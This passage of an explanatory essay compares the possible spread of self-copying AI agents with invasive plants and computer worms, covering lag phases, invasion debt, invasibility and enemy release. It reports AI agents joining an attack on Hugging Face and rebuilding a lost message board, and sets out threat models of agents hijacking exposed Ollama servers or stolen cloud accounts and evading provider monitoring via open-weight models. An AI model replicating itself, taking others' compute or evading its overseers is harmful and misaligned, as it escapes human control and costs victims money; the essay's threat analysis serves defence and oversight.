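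Adding agents can also hurt performance on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The groups' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could look into different things at once, to 70% worse on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. Groups tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Spreading to new machines involves both kinds of work, because agents can search for weak targets in parallel but have to break in and install a model step by step. However, the study gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget, whereas a growing population in Crawley and Tanaka's model brings more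 computing power with it, so the declines are weaker evidence against that model than they look.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that parallel agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He is discussing whether AI can rapidly improve itself, but the point would also apply here, because a small β makes the critical size too large to reach.

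Speed alone can lower the critical size, though. The loss rate μ is the share of units lost during one attempt, so a group that finishes its attempts in half the time loses about half as many units per attempt. In the example, this lowers the break-even rate from 0.20 to 0.10, which 16 agents already reach. Zhan and colleagues found large gains in speed. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while 8 agents needed an hour and a half.

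Group size may also affect what agents try to do, which the model leaves out. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, summarises experiments in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose a word and earned a reward for matching. Some groups settled on a word that their members disfavoured when asked alone. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups, but the size at which they became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the AI model and the words. Choosing a word is very different from deciding to break into a server, but a test of how willing one agent is to replicate may still be a poor guide to how a thousand of them would behave.

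Crawley and Tanaka's model predicts that a critical size can exist, but it does not locate one for any current system. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the model or a detailed reply. OpenAI's cybersecurity results come from 16 agents, but the company has run 10,000 at once. With the example's figures, a 10% success rate at 16 agents becomes 28% at 10,000, well above break-even. With a β of 0.01, it becomes about 16%, and the population dies out. To tell the two cases apart, a laboratory would have to measure how often groups of several sizes add working agents in a closed environment, and how quickly defenders remove them. Crawley and Tanaka propose taking these measurements before each increase in the number of agents deployed, a practice they call population pacing.

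## How long do introduced species stay quiet before they spread?

A population that is large enough to grow can still go unnoticed for decades. The earliest British record of the sycamore, a tree from mainland Europe, dates from 1613. According to *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024), it began to spread rapidly about 320 years later. Ecologists call the time between a species' arrival and the start of its rapid spread the lag phase. Removing a future pest is cheapest during this phase, but that is also when it is hardest to tell from a plant that will stay rare.

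Ecologists measure the lag in two ways. *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* (Brändle and Brandl, 2012) notes that most ecologists count from a species' first appearance in the wild to the start of its rapid spread. Others count from its first planting to its first appearance in the wild. Suppose gardeners first planted a tree species in 1750, botanists first saw it growing wild in 1900, and it began to spread rapidly in 1950. The first method gives a lag of 50 years and the second gives 150.

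### Measured lags

*Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz* (Kowarik 1995), a German paper on non-native plants and conservation, reports that 184 foreign woody species in Berlin and Brandenburg took an average of 147 years to go from first planting to first spread. Since 1780, 210 such species had begun to spread there, while German parks and gardens held about 3,150. Kowarik therefore expected more to spread, and named the princess tree, *Paulownia tomentosa*, as a candidate. He added in a footnote that it had been found on 7 October 1995, growing by itself against a house wall in the middle of Berlin.

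Species counted as having spread here even if they never established. Of the 182 species that had begun to spread in Berlin itself, 16% had since died out, 53% survived only as casuals, and 31% had established.

Brändle and Brandl looked at 53 of the Brandenburg species, whose lags ran from 29 years for the black cherry to 415 for the peach. All these figures rest on old planting lists and on regional plant guides that botanists revised only every few decades, so a tree may have grown wild for a generation before anyone published a record of it. Better records give shorter lags. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* covers plantings in Hawaii where staff reported escapes as they happened. Among species that later became pests, woody plants took 14 years on average to start spreading and herbs took 5. The tropical climate may explain part of the difference, and so may the choice of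 species, since pests probably start spreading sooner than other escaped plants.

The average lag in New Zealand falls in between. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) tracks 1,395 ornamental species through nursery catalogues going back more than 130 years. By 2020, 340 of them (24%) had established in the wild, after 60 years on average. Those that later invaded natural areas had established faster than the others, and how often nurseries sold them did not explain the difference.

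The largest study uses the more common definition. Robeck and colleagues used dated specimens of 3,505 plant species from nine regions, including Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States. Many species occur in several regions, so this gave 5,711 histories, one for each species in each region. They found a lag in 35% of these histories, and the lags averaged 40 years. Of the lags they found, 13% in the United Kingdom and 5% in the United States lasted more than a century.

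Among 1,292 plant species established in more than one region, 12% had a lag in every region, 58% in only some, and 30% in none. So for most of these plants, a quick start in one region doesn't reliably predict a quick start in another.

Introduced animals also have lags before they spread. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* lists cases among invertebrates, birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles, and adds that nobody can yet predict these lags.

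### Lags that come from the records

A species can seem to stay quiet and then spread suddenly even if it has grown at the same rate all along. Suppose a plant starts with 10 members and doubles every three years. It reaches 10,000 after about ten doublings, or 30 years. After 15 years there are only 320 plants, and half of the total increase comes in the last three years. If botanists notice the plant only once there are several thousand, they will report a quiet period of over 20 years followed by a sudden spread. A population that doubled every five days would grow as much in 50 days.

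Osunkoya (2021) reports that some ecologists regard lags as artefacts of dividing a single process into two stages. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* (2015), also reject the idea that exponential growth has a built-in lag. A true lag requires a change in how the population grows or moves.

Sahara mustard, a weed of the American southwest, seems to have had no lag before it spread. *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion*, a 2019 paper on its spread, fits a single straight line to the logarithm of its range over time, with a slope that corresponds to the range doubling about every 3.7 years.

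The number of people looking also changes. Suppose botanists collect 100 specimens of foreign plants a year until 1900, including one of a certain weed, and 1,000 a year afterwards, including ten of the weed. The weed's specimens rise tenfold, but its share stays at 1%, so the increase is no evidence that the weed has become more common.

*Lag-phases in alien plant invasions* (2010) was an early attempt to allow for this. It covers 105 New Zealand weeds, nearly all of which appeared to have a lag, usually of 20 to 30 years. Larkin (2012) applied the same method to the American Midwest and found lags in 77% of 257 histories. Those lags averaged 47 years, and the longest was 140.

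Both analyses added up the specimens year by year and fitted two curves to the running total. Hyndman and colleagues object that each point in a running total contains all the earlier ones, so an error in one year carries into every later year, and the fit looks more certain than it is. They modelled the yearly count instead. If N is the number of specimens of all foreign plants collected in year t, the expected number for one species is

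N × e^f(t)

The function f(t) measures how common the species is relative to collecting effort. A lag exists if f stays flat and then rises. When this method was applied to the same data, lags appeared in only 28% of the New Zealand histories, down from 95%, and in 40% of the Midwestern ones. Robeck and colleagues also used it, which is one reason their 35% is so much lower than older estimates.

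The correction doesn't fix bad records. For one seaside plant, the method estimated a lag in Australia during years when collection sites show the plant was spreading quickly around the continent. Records can also make a lag look too short, because the first specimen may be collected long after the plant arrives. Australia's first specimen of a related species is labelled as "known there wild since 20 years". Hyndman and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any statistical analysis of such data, including their own.

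### Invasion debt

If species take decades to escape, some of next century's weeds are already in gardens. Ecologists use the term "invasion debt" for the future invasions that will result from past introductions. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* analyzes this debt with the hazard function, a tool from medical statistics that here gives the chance that a species still confined to cultivation will escape in a given year.

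If a country imports ten new garden plant species a year for a century, and each has a 0.5% chance of escaping in any year, about 213 of the 1,000 will have escaped by the end of the century. If the country then bans all new imports, about 174 more will escape over the next 50 years.

The same example shows that an average lag can be misleading. With a 0.5% chance of escaping each year, the average wait is 200 years. But a botanist who studies the 213 escaped species will find an average lag of about 31 years, because the slower ones haven't escaped yet. In Brändle and Brandl's analysis, the time since a species' introduction was by far the strongest predictor of its lag, as we would expect from this effect.

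New Zealand began strictly limiting imports of ornamental plants only in the last 30 years, half the average lag there, so its debt is probably large. But the example assumes that every plant escapes eventually. Some of the 1,055 New Zealand ornamentals that have not established never will, because the climate does not suit them or they cannot set seed there. The yearly chance of escape also varies and should rise as people plant more of a species, so past lags may be longer than those of plants that garden centres now sell by the million.

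### Why a species starts to spread

Some lags are real, and ecologists have proposed several causes. One is an Allee effect, which holds a population back until it passes a critical size. Another is the absence of a species the newcomer needs, such as a pollinator. Some Asian fig trees in Florida produced no seedlings until their pollinating wasps arrived.

A species may also start out in a climate that doesn't suit it well. People bring plants in through ports and grow them around cities, and a seed can take many years to reach a district with a better climate. Robeck and colleagues tested this on the 553 histories with enough records. In 81% of them, the average climate where the plant grew shifted significantly once the lag ended, usually towards colder climates. On average, 44% of the later records came from climates outside the range the plant had occupied during its lag.

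A plant that spreads for any reason will reach new climates, though, so the climate shift could be a result of the spread. To check, Robeck and colleagues split the histories of 1,849 species without a lag into an early and a late part, and found smaller shifts than in the species with a lag. That supports their case, but a lag by definition yields few specimens, and a few specimens poorly show where a plant can live. The shift was smaller for species with more records from the lag, and Robeck and colleagues do not rule out sampling problems.

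A change in the environment can end a lag even if the plant stays in the same place. In Berlin, unusually many woody species began to spread in the second half of the twentieth century. Kowarik attributes this partly to wartime bombing, which left rubble fields with few competing plants. Many of the introduced species also grow better in warm conditions, and the climate had been warming since the mid-nineteenth century, most of all in the city. The evidence is a match in timing, but dozens of species began to spread in the same period after very different lengths of time in the city, which is hard to explain by anything within the plants.

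New arrivals of the same species can also end a lag. They bring mates, and *Genetic Bottlenecks in Time and Space* notes that they bring new gene combinations when they come from different parts of the native range.

The last explanation is evolution. A small founding population may be poorly suited to its new home and need generations of natural selection, or a chance hybridisation, before it thrives. Common cordgrass is the textbook example. An American cordgrass reached southern England in the nineteenth century and crossed with the native species. The hybrid was sterile until its chromosomes doubled. The resulting fertile plant spread over mudflats around Britain and, with human help, far beyond. Brändle and Brandl nevertheless find the general evidence for hybridisation unconvincing.

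Chromosome doubling has given 12 of their 53 species more than the usual two sets of chromosomes. These took 112 years on average to escape, against 165 for the other 41, and the difference held after adjusting for time since introduction. Extra sets may speed up adaptation by giving selection more combinations to work on. They may also make a plant hardier from the start, in which case no evolution is needed. Trees have longer generations than shrubs but did not take significantly longer to escape, which is some evidence against the idea that the plants needed time to adapt.

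Evolution after introduction is much better documented once spread is under way. The animals at the edge of an expanding range are the ones that travelled farthest, and they breed with each other, which biologists call spatial sorting. The cane toad's front in northern Australia advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the decades after people released the toads in 1935, and over 50 a year by the early 2000s. Toads at the front also have longer legs. But *The spread of non‐native species* describes how each new edge population comes from a few founders, so edge populations repeatedly lose genetic variety and can accumulate harmful mutations, while selection in the crowded core favours strong competitors.

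### How fast the spread goes

The classic formula for the speed of spread, which the ecologist John Skellam brought into the field in 1951, is

c = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate when the species is rare, and D, in square kilometres a year, measures how widely individuals scatter by moving at random. By t years after a release, the population has grown in proportion to e^(rt), while random movement has thinned it out with distance x in proportion to e^(−x²/4Dt). An observer at distance x starts to see the species when the two effects balance, so that rt = x²/4Dt. Solving for x gives x = 2t√(rD), so the front advances at a constant speed of 2√(rD). With r = 0.5 a year and D = 8, the speed is 4 kilometres a year, and quadrupling r would only double it.

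Real species spread less regularly. House sparrows averaged 17 kilometres a year in the United States and 28 in Europe, and in Australia their speed ranged from 6 to over 100. The formula fails when a few individuals travel very far, for example in a truck or in ballast water, and start colonies ahead of the front. These colonies grow, merge with the front and send out colonists of their own. Sahara mustard fits this pattern better than it fits a steady front, because when a front moves at a constant speed, the range's radius grows steadily and its area cannot keep doubling at regular intervals.

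For species that travel with people, some modellers therefore replace the map with a network of ports, roads or river basins, where two harbours an ocean apart can be neighbours. The internet is an extreme case. A message crosses the world in a fraction of a second, so a program that picks its targets at random can reach a machine in Finland as easily as one in the next room. Its spread has no front, and the speed depends only on how fast the program multiplies. Where it can spread depends on which machines accept a connection.

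Computer worms have shown how fast software can spread. Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, a month after Microsoft had published a fix. Its first version spread poorly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, was small enough to fit into a single short message. It reached over 90% of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines in ten minutes.

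| Population | Doubling time | From 10 to 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| The plant in the example | 3 years | 30 years |
| An AI agent that copies itself every few days | 5 days | 50 days |
| Code Red, corrected version | 37 minutes | about 6 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | about 85 seconds |

Slammer spread with almost no lag after its release in January 2003. The delay came before the release, in the six months after Microsoft patched the flaw the worm exploited. Vulnerable machines were there, and David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, presented code that exploited it at a conference in the summer of 2002, but nobody had yet released a worm.

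An AI agent that copies its model to each new machine cannot match these speeds, though distance doesn't slow it down. A 119-gigabyte model takes about 16 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the agent still has to break into the machine and get the model running.

### Which delays would apply to AI agents

Early growth would be as hard to notice in AI agents as in plants, because a dozen agents on rented servers look like ordinary customers. Once someone noticed, though, defenders would have less time to respond. Suppose they discover a self-copying population when it has 1,000 units and take two weeks to agree on a response. If the population doubles every five days, it will have about 7,000 units by then. A weed that doubles every three years grows by less than 1% in two weeks. Zhou and Freeman also estimated a doubling time of days for small models on cheap devices,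 so the five-day figure is not far-fetched, though nobody has observed such a population outside a test.

Poor recording is also a problem with AI agents, but for different reasons. Computers can log the exact minute of an event, so METR could date the first message on the agents' board to an evening in July. But companies decide what to log and what to publish. After the Hugging Face attack, more people are looking for rogue agents, so reports will rise even if the behaviour doesn't become more common. Hyndman and colleagues' correction would help. If reports go from 5 to 40 a year while the number of agents at work grows eightfold, the number of reports per agent has not changed.

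Slow exploration would mostly not delay AI agents. A pine may need decades to get a seed into the right valley, whereas one server with a fast connection can probe all of the roughly four billion IPv4 internet addresses in under an hour. But finding a machine is easier than breaking into it, and few machines have the large GPUs that a capable model needs, so an agent could search everywhere within a day and still find too few machines it could run on.

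Changes in the environment are probably the most important cause of delayed spread in AI agents. New software flaws appear every week, hardware gets cheaper, and a provider can relax its checks on new accounts. Any of these could let agents spread, as rubble did for Berlin's foreign trees, and would help all copies at once.

An upgrade of the model has a similar effect. If 6% of copying attempts succeed and 7% of copies disappear per attempt, a population of agents shrinks by 1% each time, and an observer would reasonably call it harmless. If a better model doubles the success rate to 12%, the population grows by 5% per attempt, and at an hour per attempt it doubles in about 14 hours. Agents that rent their model from a provider may need to change only one line in a settings file to upgrade. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a long quiet record is weak evidence that a population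 will stay quiet after an upgrade.

Open-weight models also create something like an invasion debt. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and better tools can make it more capable years later. A ban on new releases would not affect those copies, just as New Zealand's import rules did not affect the plants already in its gardens. This debt may fade faster than the botanical kind, though. A tree from 1900 still sheds seed, but hardly anyone runs a three-year-old model, and an agent choosing a model for its copies would have little reason to pick one that old.

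Software mostly doesn't have to wait for a favourable mutation. The first version of the Code Red worm had a defect that would have kept it rare indefinitely, and a programmer removed it within a week. Agents can similarly edit their own instructions and notes, and can copy a method that works from another agent without hybridising. The underlying model is harder to change, because retraining it takes far more computing power than rewriting a text file. Agents' abilities would therefore tend to improve in jumps, when a developer releases a better model.

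Even blind selection would act quickly, because generations are short. A variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals needs about 73 generations to go from 0.1% of the population to half. That takes over two centuries if a generation lasts three years, but about three days if it lasts one hour.

In a 2026 forum discussion of agents that copy only their text files and rent a model, one commenter predicted that they would be "very r-selected", the ecologists' term for species that produce many offspring and put little into each. The commenter expected that as soon as a niche could support a few of these agents, it and all the neighbouring niches would immediately fill to capacity, because an agent would work out which changes would help it and start a copy with those changes.

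Others in the discussion were less sure. Such agents needed expensive models at the time, and the few companies that sold access could cut them off. Many lineages also die out, and a change that an agent expects to help may hurt. "Immediately" could also mean weeks, since a population that starts from one unit and doubles daily takes 17 days to pass 100,000. But the forecast is compatible with a long lag, in which agents wait for a niche to open and then fill it quickly. Slammer had a similar lag, with its targets lying open for months before the worm spread. The commenter gave a 50% chance of seeing such agents by the end of 2026, and so far none have appeared.

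It is also disputed whether selection would make AI systems more dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it would. Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves, and AI systems have all three. He reasons that competing companies and armies will keep the systems that win, and that deceiving people or gathering power often helps a system win. This can happen without any AI copying itself, because customers and managers do the selecting.

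Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* with the domestication argument that Boudry has since repeated in Quillette. Competition alone does not refute the argument, since cattle farmers compete and still breed docile animals. It is convincing for traits that buyers can see, but weaker for deception, which is by nature hidden from them.

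## What makes a place easy to invade?

Many of the plants in Robeck and colleagues' study began to spread immediately in one region and only after decades in another. The plants are much the same in both regions, so some of the difference probably comes from the place. Ecologists call a place's openness to newcomers its invasibility. They have explained it by the resources that residents leave unused, the resistance they put up, and the enemies that a newcomer leaves behind.

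### Unused resources

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000) proposed in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities* that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused light, water or nutrients rises. This can happen because supply increases, as in a wet year or after fertiliser is added, or because grazing, disease or digging reduces how much the resident plants take up.

Suppose a meadow's soil supplies 100 units of nitrogen and the resident plants take up 95, leaving 5 for a newcomer. If fertiliser adds 20 units before the residents can respond, 25 are free. If burrowing animals instead kill plants that were using 30 units, 35 are free. If both happen at once, 55 are free.

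On this account, a place's invasibility changes from year to year, and a seed benefits only if it arrives while resources are going unused. A mild drought makes a meadow harder to invade because it leaves less spare water, but a severe one can make it easier to invade once rain returns, because it kills resident plants. Davis and colleagues also predict that neither the number of species in a community nor its productivity will reliably show how invasible it is, since any community can use nearly all of its resources or leave many unused.

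The best illustration comes from an infertile limestone grassland near Buxton, in England. In 1990 ecologists sowed 54 species that did not grow there into 18 plots, each a grid of patches with different levels of fertiliser and disturbance. Every patch received the same seeds, so neither the number of arrivals nor the choice of species could explain the differences between patches. By 1995 the sown species covered more ground in patches with more fertiliser or more disturbance, and each strengthened the other's effect.

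Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, disturbed one-square-metre plots in grasslands in Montana and in La Pampa, Argentina, and added seeds of introduced species to some of them. Disturbance made both grasslands easier to invade. With or without disturbance, the Montana grassland was easier to invade than the one in La Pampa, although it had more species and was less productive, which is consistent with the fluctuating resource hypothesis.

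But the theory does not predict which species will benefit from an opening, since spare nitrogen should help a native seedling as much as a foreign one. In Montana plots where nobody had added seeds, disturbance cut native plant cover by more than half and more than tripled introduced plant cover. Introduced annuals accounted for most of the gain. The researchers suspect that these annuals were suited to disturbed ground, either because of which species people happened to bring or because of where those species evolved.

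Newcomers may gain an advantage only when more than one resource increases. *Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants* describes experiments in China and Germany in which extra nutrients or extra light alone helped native and introduced plants equally. Introduced plants outgrew natives only when both increased. In *Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants*, fertiliser multiplied the invaders' biomass by about 3.7 and the natives' by about 2, but the invaders' share of the total did not clearly rise. Spare resources therefore help whatever is present grow, but they favour newcomers only in some cases.

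Davis and colleagues were unsure how far the theory applies to animals, because an aggressive animal can take food or territory that a resident is already using.

### Exposed computers and stolen accounts

Like aggressive animals, AI agents can take resources that others are already using. An agent can't use an idle computer behind a strong password, but it could run a new copy of itself on a busy computer with a weak password, at the owner's expense. So the resource to measure is the computing power an intruder can reach, whether or not anyone is using it.

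Some computing power can be used without a break-in. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but users can open it to the internet, and it requires no password. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. An agent that consists of a few text files could send its questions to one of these servers instead of paying a provider. The total includes every server seen during the scanning, so fewer were open on any one day, and many home machines can run only small models.

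Stolen accounts offer access to better models. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, which could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Unlike soil, a cloud provider keeps supplying computing power as the customer uses it, until the account reaches a spending limit or somebody notices the bill. The theory subtracts uptake from supply, but that doesn't work here because a company can use its account heavily and still leave plenty for a thief.

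The theory's account of timing carries over better. Davis and colleagues predict that a community will be more open to invasion when its residents take longer to use up a new supply of resources. For computers, the counterpart is the time owners take to repair a software flaw, since openings appear when someone discovers a flaw and shrink as owners install the fix. Repairs can take years on cheap household devices, some of which may soon be able to run small models.

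Plants also depend on luck much more than agents do. If a field has bare ground in one year out of ten, and a weed's seeds independently reach it in one year out of ten, the two coincide once a century on average. An agent that scans the same addresses every day will find nearly every opening that lasts longer than a day. But criminals have spent years looking for unprotected machines to mine cryptocurrency on, so an opening that an agent can find easily may already be taken.

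### Do diverse communities resist newcomers?

Elton argued in 1958 that communities with many species are harder to invade than those with few. Resident species can hinder a newcomer by competing with it, eating it or infecting it, which ecologists call biotic resistance.

*Biodiversity increases resistance of grasslands against plant invasions under multiple environmental changes*, a meta-analysis of 1,010 observations from 25 grassland studies, supports Elton and describes two reasons why diversity might help a community resist invasion. A community with more species is likely to use more of the available space, soil and light, which leaves less for a newcomer. It is also more likely to include at least one very strong competitor.

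Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, found that resident competitors and herbivores were about equally effective at reducing the success of introduced plants. They found little evidence that residents could keep a species out completely; their usual effect was to limit how abundant it became once established.

Over larger areas, the pattern that Elton expected reverses. Peng and colleagues pooled 101 observational studies, which *Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis* summarises. On average, places with more native species also had more introduced ones, and the link grew stronger as the sampled areas got larger. Jason Fridley and colleagues called the contrast between small and large areas the "invasion paradox" in 2007. (Pearson uses the same phrase for a different puzzle, the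 success of newcomers against locally adapted natives.)

Both patterns can hold at once, as in these six invented plots.

| Place | Native species in the plot | Ground covered by introduced plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dry hillside | 5 | 6% |
| Dry hillside | 10 | 2% |
| Meadow | 15 | 14% |
| Meadow | 20 | 10% |
| River plain | 25 | 22% |
| River plain | 30 | 18% |

Within each place, introduced species cover less of the plot with more native species, because neighbouring plants compete for the same light and soil. But across the three places, introduced cover rises with the number of native species, because water and good soil favour both groups. A large area also contains more kinds of habitat, so it has room for more native and introduced species.

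*Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* questions part of this picture because most small-scale studies that support Elton measured how well the invaders grew or survived, whereas large-scale studies usually counted species. A diverse plot may slow its invaders' growth without having fewer invading species, so the reversal between small and large scales partly reflects a change in what ecologists measured.

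The number of arrivals can also hide a place's resistance to invasion. Pearson points out that people may introduce more species to some places than to others, and that a heavy supply of seeds can overwhelm competition from residents. Enough seedlings then find gaps to keep the population going, but a plant that competes poorly won't spread far from its source and will disappear when the supply stops.

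A species count also leaves out how the species interact. Physics World's *Can native superorganisms keep invasive species at bay?* describes a model by Samuel Bray and colleagues at Stanford in which two native species each produce a substance that the other needs. An invader fitter than either native can still fail, because it has to outcompete the pair. In other versions of the model, the invader eliminates both natives or lives alongside them. The result is mathematical, and the article reports no field test.

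### Uniform software

In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security researchers made a similar argument about computers in *CyberInsecurity*. They warned that one flaw could endanger most machines at once because so many ran Microsoft software.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, and each operating system has a 2% chance of having an open flaw at any given time. If all the computers run the same system, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 are vulnerable. If they are split evenly among 20 systems with independent flaws, there is a 33% chance that at least one system has an open flaw, but when that happens, usually only 50 computers are vulnerable. On average, 20 computers are vulnerable in either case.

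The varied network is easier to get into but harder to take over. A thief who needs only one machine benefits from the variety, but a self-copying population needs many. Suppose each copy tries 10 machines before someone removes it, and gets into every one that has the flaw. In the uniform network, if its machines have the flaw, each copy leaves 10 new ones. In the varied network, each leaves half a copy on average, so the population dies out.

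This protection depends on each copy carrying a single attack, as Slammer's copies did. An agent that can attack 5 of the 20 systems leaves 2.5 copies on average, so its population grows even in the varied network. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread through a mixed network by choosing different attacks for different machines. Because they had planted the weaknesses, the test doesn't measure how much protection variety gives in an ordinary network, but it does show that an agent can cross between systems that would have stopped a fixed worm.

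Machines that look different can also share a weakness, which makes them effectively one species to an intruder that can exploit it. In 2016 the Mirai worm infected about 600,000 devices at its peak, including cameras, routers and video recorders from many manufacturers, by trying about 60 common or factory-set combinations of username and password.

Mirai is also an example of biotic resistance. Once on a device, it shut down rival malware and closed the remote-login services through which others could get in. Hajime, a worm that spread to the same kinds of device, blocked several of the entry points Mirai used but carried no attack code of its own. An AI agent looking for machines would meet programs like these, as well as criminals who want the same GPUs for mining. As with plants, these competitors would probably limit the agent's numbers more often than keep it out, since they defend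 only the machines they hold.

Uniformity also matters if a population grows by recruiting other agents, which Crawley and Tanaka count as additions. Many of today's agents run on a few companies' models, and a message that persuades one copy of a model may persuade many others. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents that had spent some hours on the message board joined the attack, but they also shared a task and a test environment, so the model alone may not explain it.

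### Enemies left behind

A newcomer may also do well because it left its natural enemies behind, an idea ecologists call the enemy release hypothesis. Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley set out its assumptions in 2002: enemies such as insects and fungi limit plant populations, they harm native plants more than the newcomer, and the newcomer's population grows faster when enemies harm it less.

The loss of enemies is well documented. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the diseases of 473 European plant species in Europe and in the United States, where the plants had become established. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* reports that the plants had on average 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses in the United States, and that those that had lost more were more often listed as noxious. Introduced plants can also escape herbivores.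 *The great escape* covers 16 plant species at 12 locations in Europe and Australia, and herbivores did about seven times more damage to them in their native European range.

Colautti and colleagues (2004) object that all introduced species lose some enemies, even the many species that stay rare, so the loss alone cannot explain why a few become abundant. A fair test has to compare the newcomer with its native competitors as well as with its relatives at home, and the hypothesis does worse on the comparison with natives. According to *When the novelty wears off*, invaders often have fewer kinds of disease than at home, but there is little evidence that they suffer less damage than natives or grow better because they have fewer diseases. Studies that count against the hypothesis outnumber those that support it.

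Introduced species can face new enemies in the places they invade. Across 63 field experiments with more than 100 introduced plant species, native herbivores suppressed the introduced plants, which had not evolved defences against them. Introduced herbivores helped the introduced plants. Introduced animals can also lose some enemies and gain others. *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions* reports that bank voles introduced to Ireland carry fewer kinds of pathogen than native wood mice, but are more likely to carry parasites of one family, the Sarcocystidae.

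Newcomers leave useful species behind too. According to *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies*, plants had 2.6 times more flower visitors and 5.8 times more herbivores in their native range than in their new one. Because the loss of herbivores was larger, the plants probably gained on balance.

Introduced species can also accumulate enemies over time. One meta-analysis suggests that their release from enemies may last as little as 50 years. *Virulence and Host Range of Fungi Associated With the Invasive Plant* cites an analysis of 124 plant species in which those introduced longer ago had more kinds of disease, as did those with larger ranges. Infections have sharply reduced the growth of *Microstegium*, an invasive grass, in some wild populations. *The great escape* found no link between the degree of release and the time since introduction, but its sample of 16 species may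 be too small to reveal one. The evidence that introduced species accumulate enemies is better than the evidence that those enemies usually end an invasion.

### Defenders as enemies

An AI agent's enemies are the people and programs that find it and shut it down. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, these enemies raise μ, the share of units lost during an attempt to add more. Suppose 6% of attempts succeed, each success adds one unit, and defenders who don't yet recognise the agent remove 1% of units per attempt. A population of 10 grows to about 1,500 after 100 attempts, which take roughly four days at an hour each. If defenders then learn to recognise the agent and remove 10% of units per attempt, the population falls to about 27 after another 100 attempts.

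In this example the agent escapes its enemies for four days, compared with decades for a plant. In practice, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents after two days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, by which time the population in the example would pass a million if it didn't run out of machines first.

Providers of AI models are unusually well placed to act as enemies, because they can see what an agent asks their models to do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them. People were directing those agents, but a provider could detect a self-copying agent and close its accounts in the same way.

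An agent that switches to an open-weight model on a hijacked machine escapes this surveillance, which is the closest match to enemy release. It also loses access to the strongest models, which are closed, much as introduced plants lose pollinators, and the hijacked machine may be too weak to run a good open model. Colautti and colleagues' objection applies here too, because every agent that runs on an open-weight model is out of reach of such a provider, and nearly all of them do ordinary work for their owners.

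Human defenders also differ from fungi and insects in ways that weaken the analogy. A fungus that adapts to a new host in Ohio has to spread before it affects the same plant in Oregon, while a security company that identifies a malicious program in one network can send a description of it to all its customers within hours. Human defenders can also act on a forecast and repair a flaw before anything has exploited it.

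But agents can adapt too. OpenAI's agents replaced their lost message board within days. Defenders therefore have to close the routes agents have already used and anticipate which ones they will try next.

People can sometimes close a digital habitat altogether, whereas land managers can't temporarily make a meadow's soil unavailable to plants. Each copy of the WannaCry worm tried to contact a particular web address before running, and stopped if the address responded. A researcher registered that address on the first day of the outbreak in 2017. When the Slammer worm spread in 2003, network operators blocked port 1434, the numbered channel through which it entered, within hours.

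The harm done by closing a habitat depends on who else uses it. Few people needed port 1434 to be open to the whole internet, so blocking it did little harm. An agent that rents a model or sends questions to a hijacked server can use the same encrypted connections as ordinary websites, so a network that blocked those connections would also cut off its own users.

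## Do introduced competitors displace the residents?

Residents can hold a newcomer back, but a newcomer that becomes established may displace them. People brought grey squirrels from North America to England in 1876, and red squirrels have since disappeared from most of England and Wales. Many other newcomers have settled in without eliminating any resident species. Ecologists' competition equations allow for both outcomes.

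### Two species in one habitat

In the 1920s the American Alfred Lotka and the Italian Vito Volterra independently extended the logistic equation to two competing species. With the newcomer as species 1 and the resident as species 2, the equations are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Each species has its own population size N, growth rate r and carrying capacity K. The new term α₁₂ measures how much one resident slows the newcomers' growth, relative to one extra newcomer. If α₁₂ is 0.6, ten residents slow the newcomers as much as six extra newcomers would. α₂₁ measures how much one newcomer slows the residents' growth, relative to one extra resident. Values below 1 are common when two species use somewhat different resources, for example when one bird eats mostly large seeds and the other mostly small ones.

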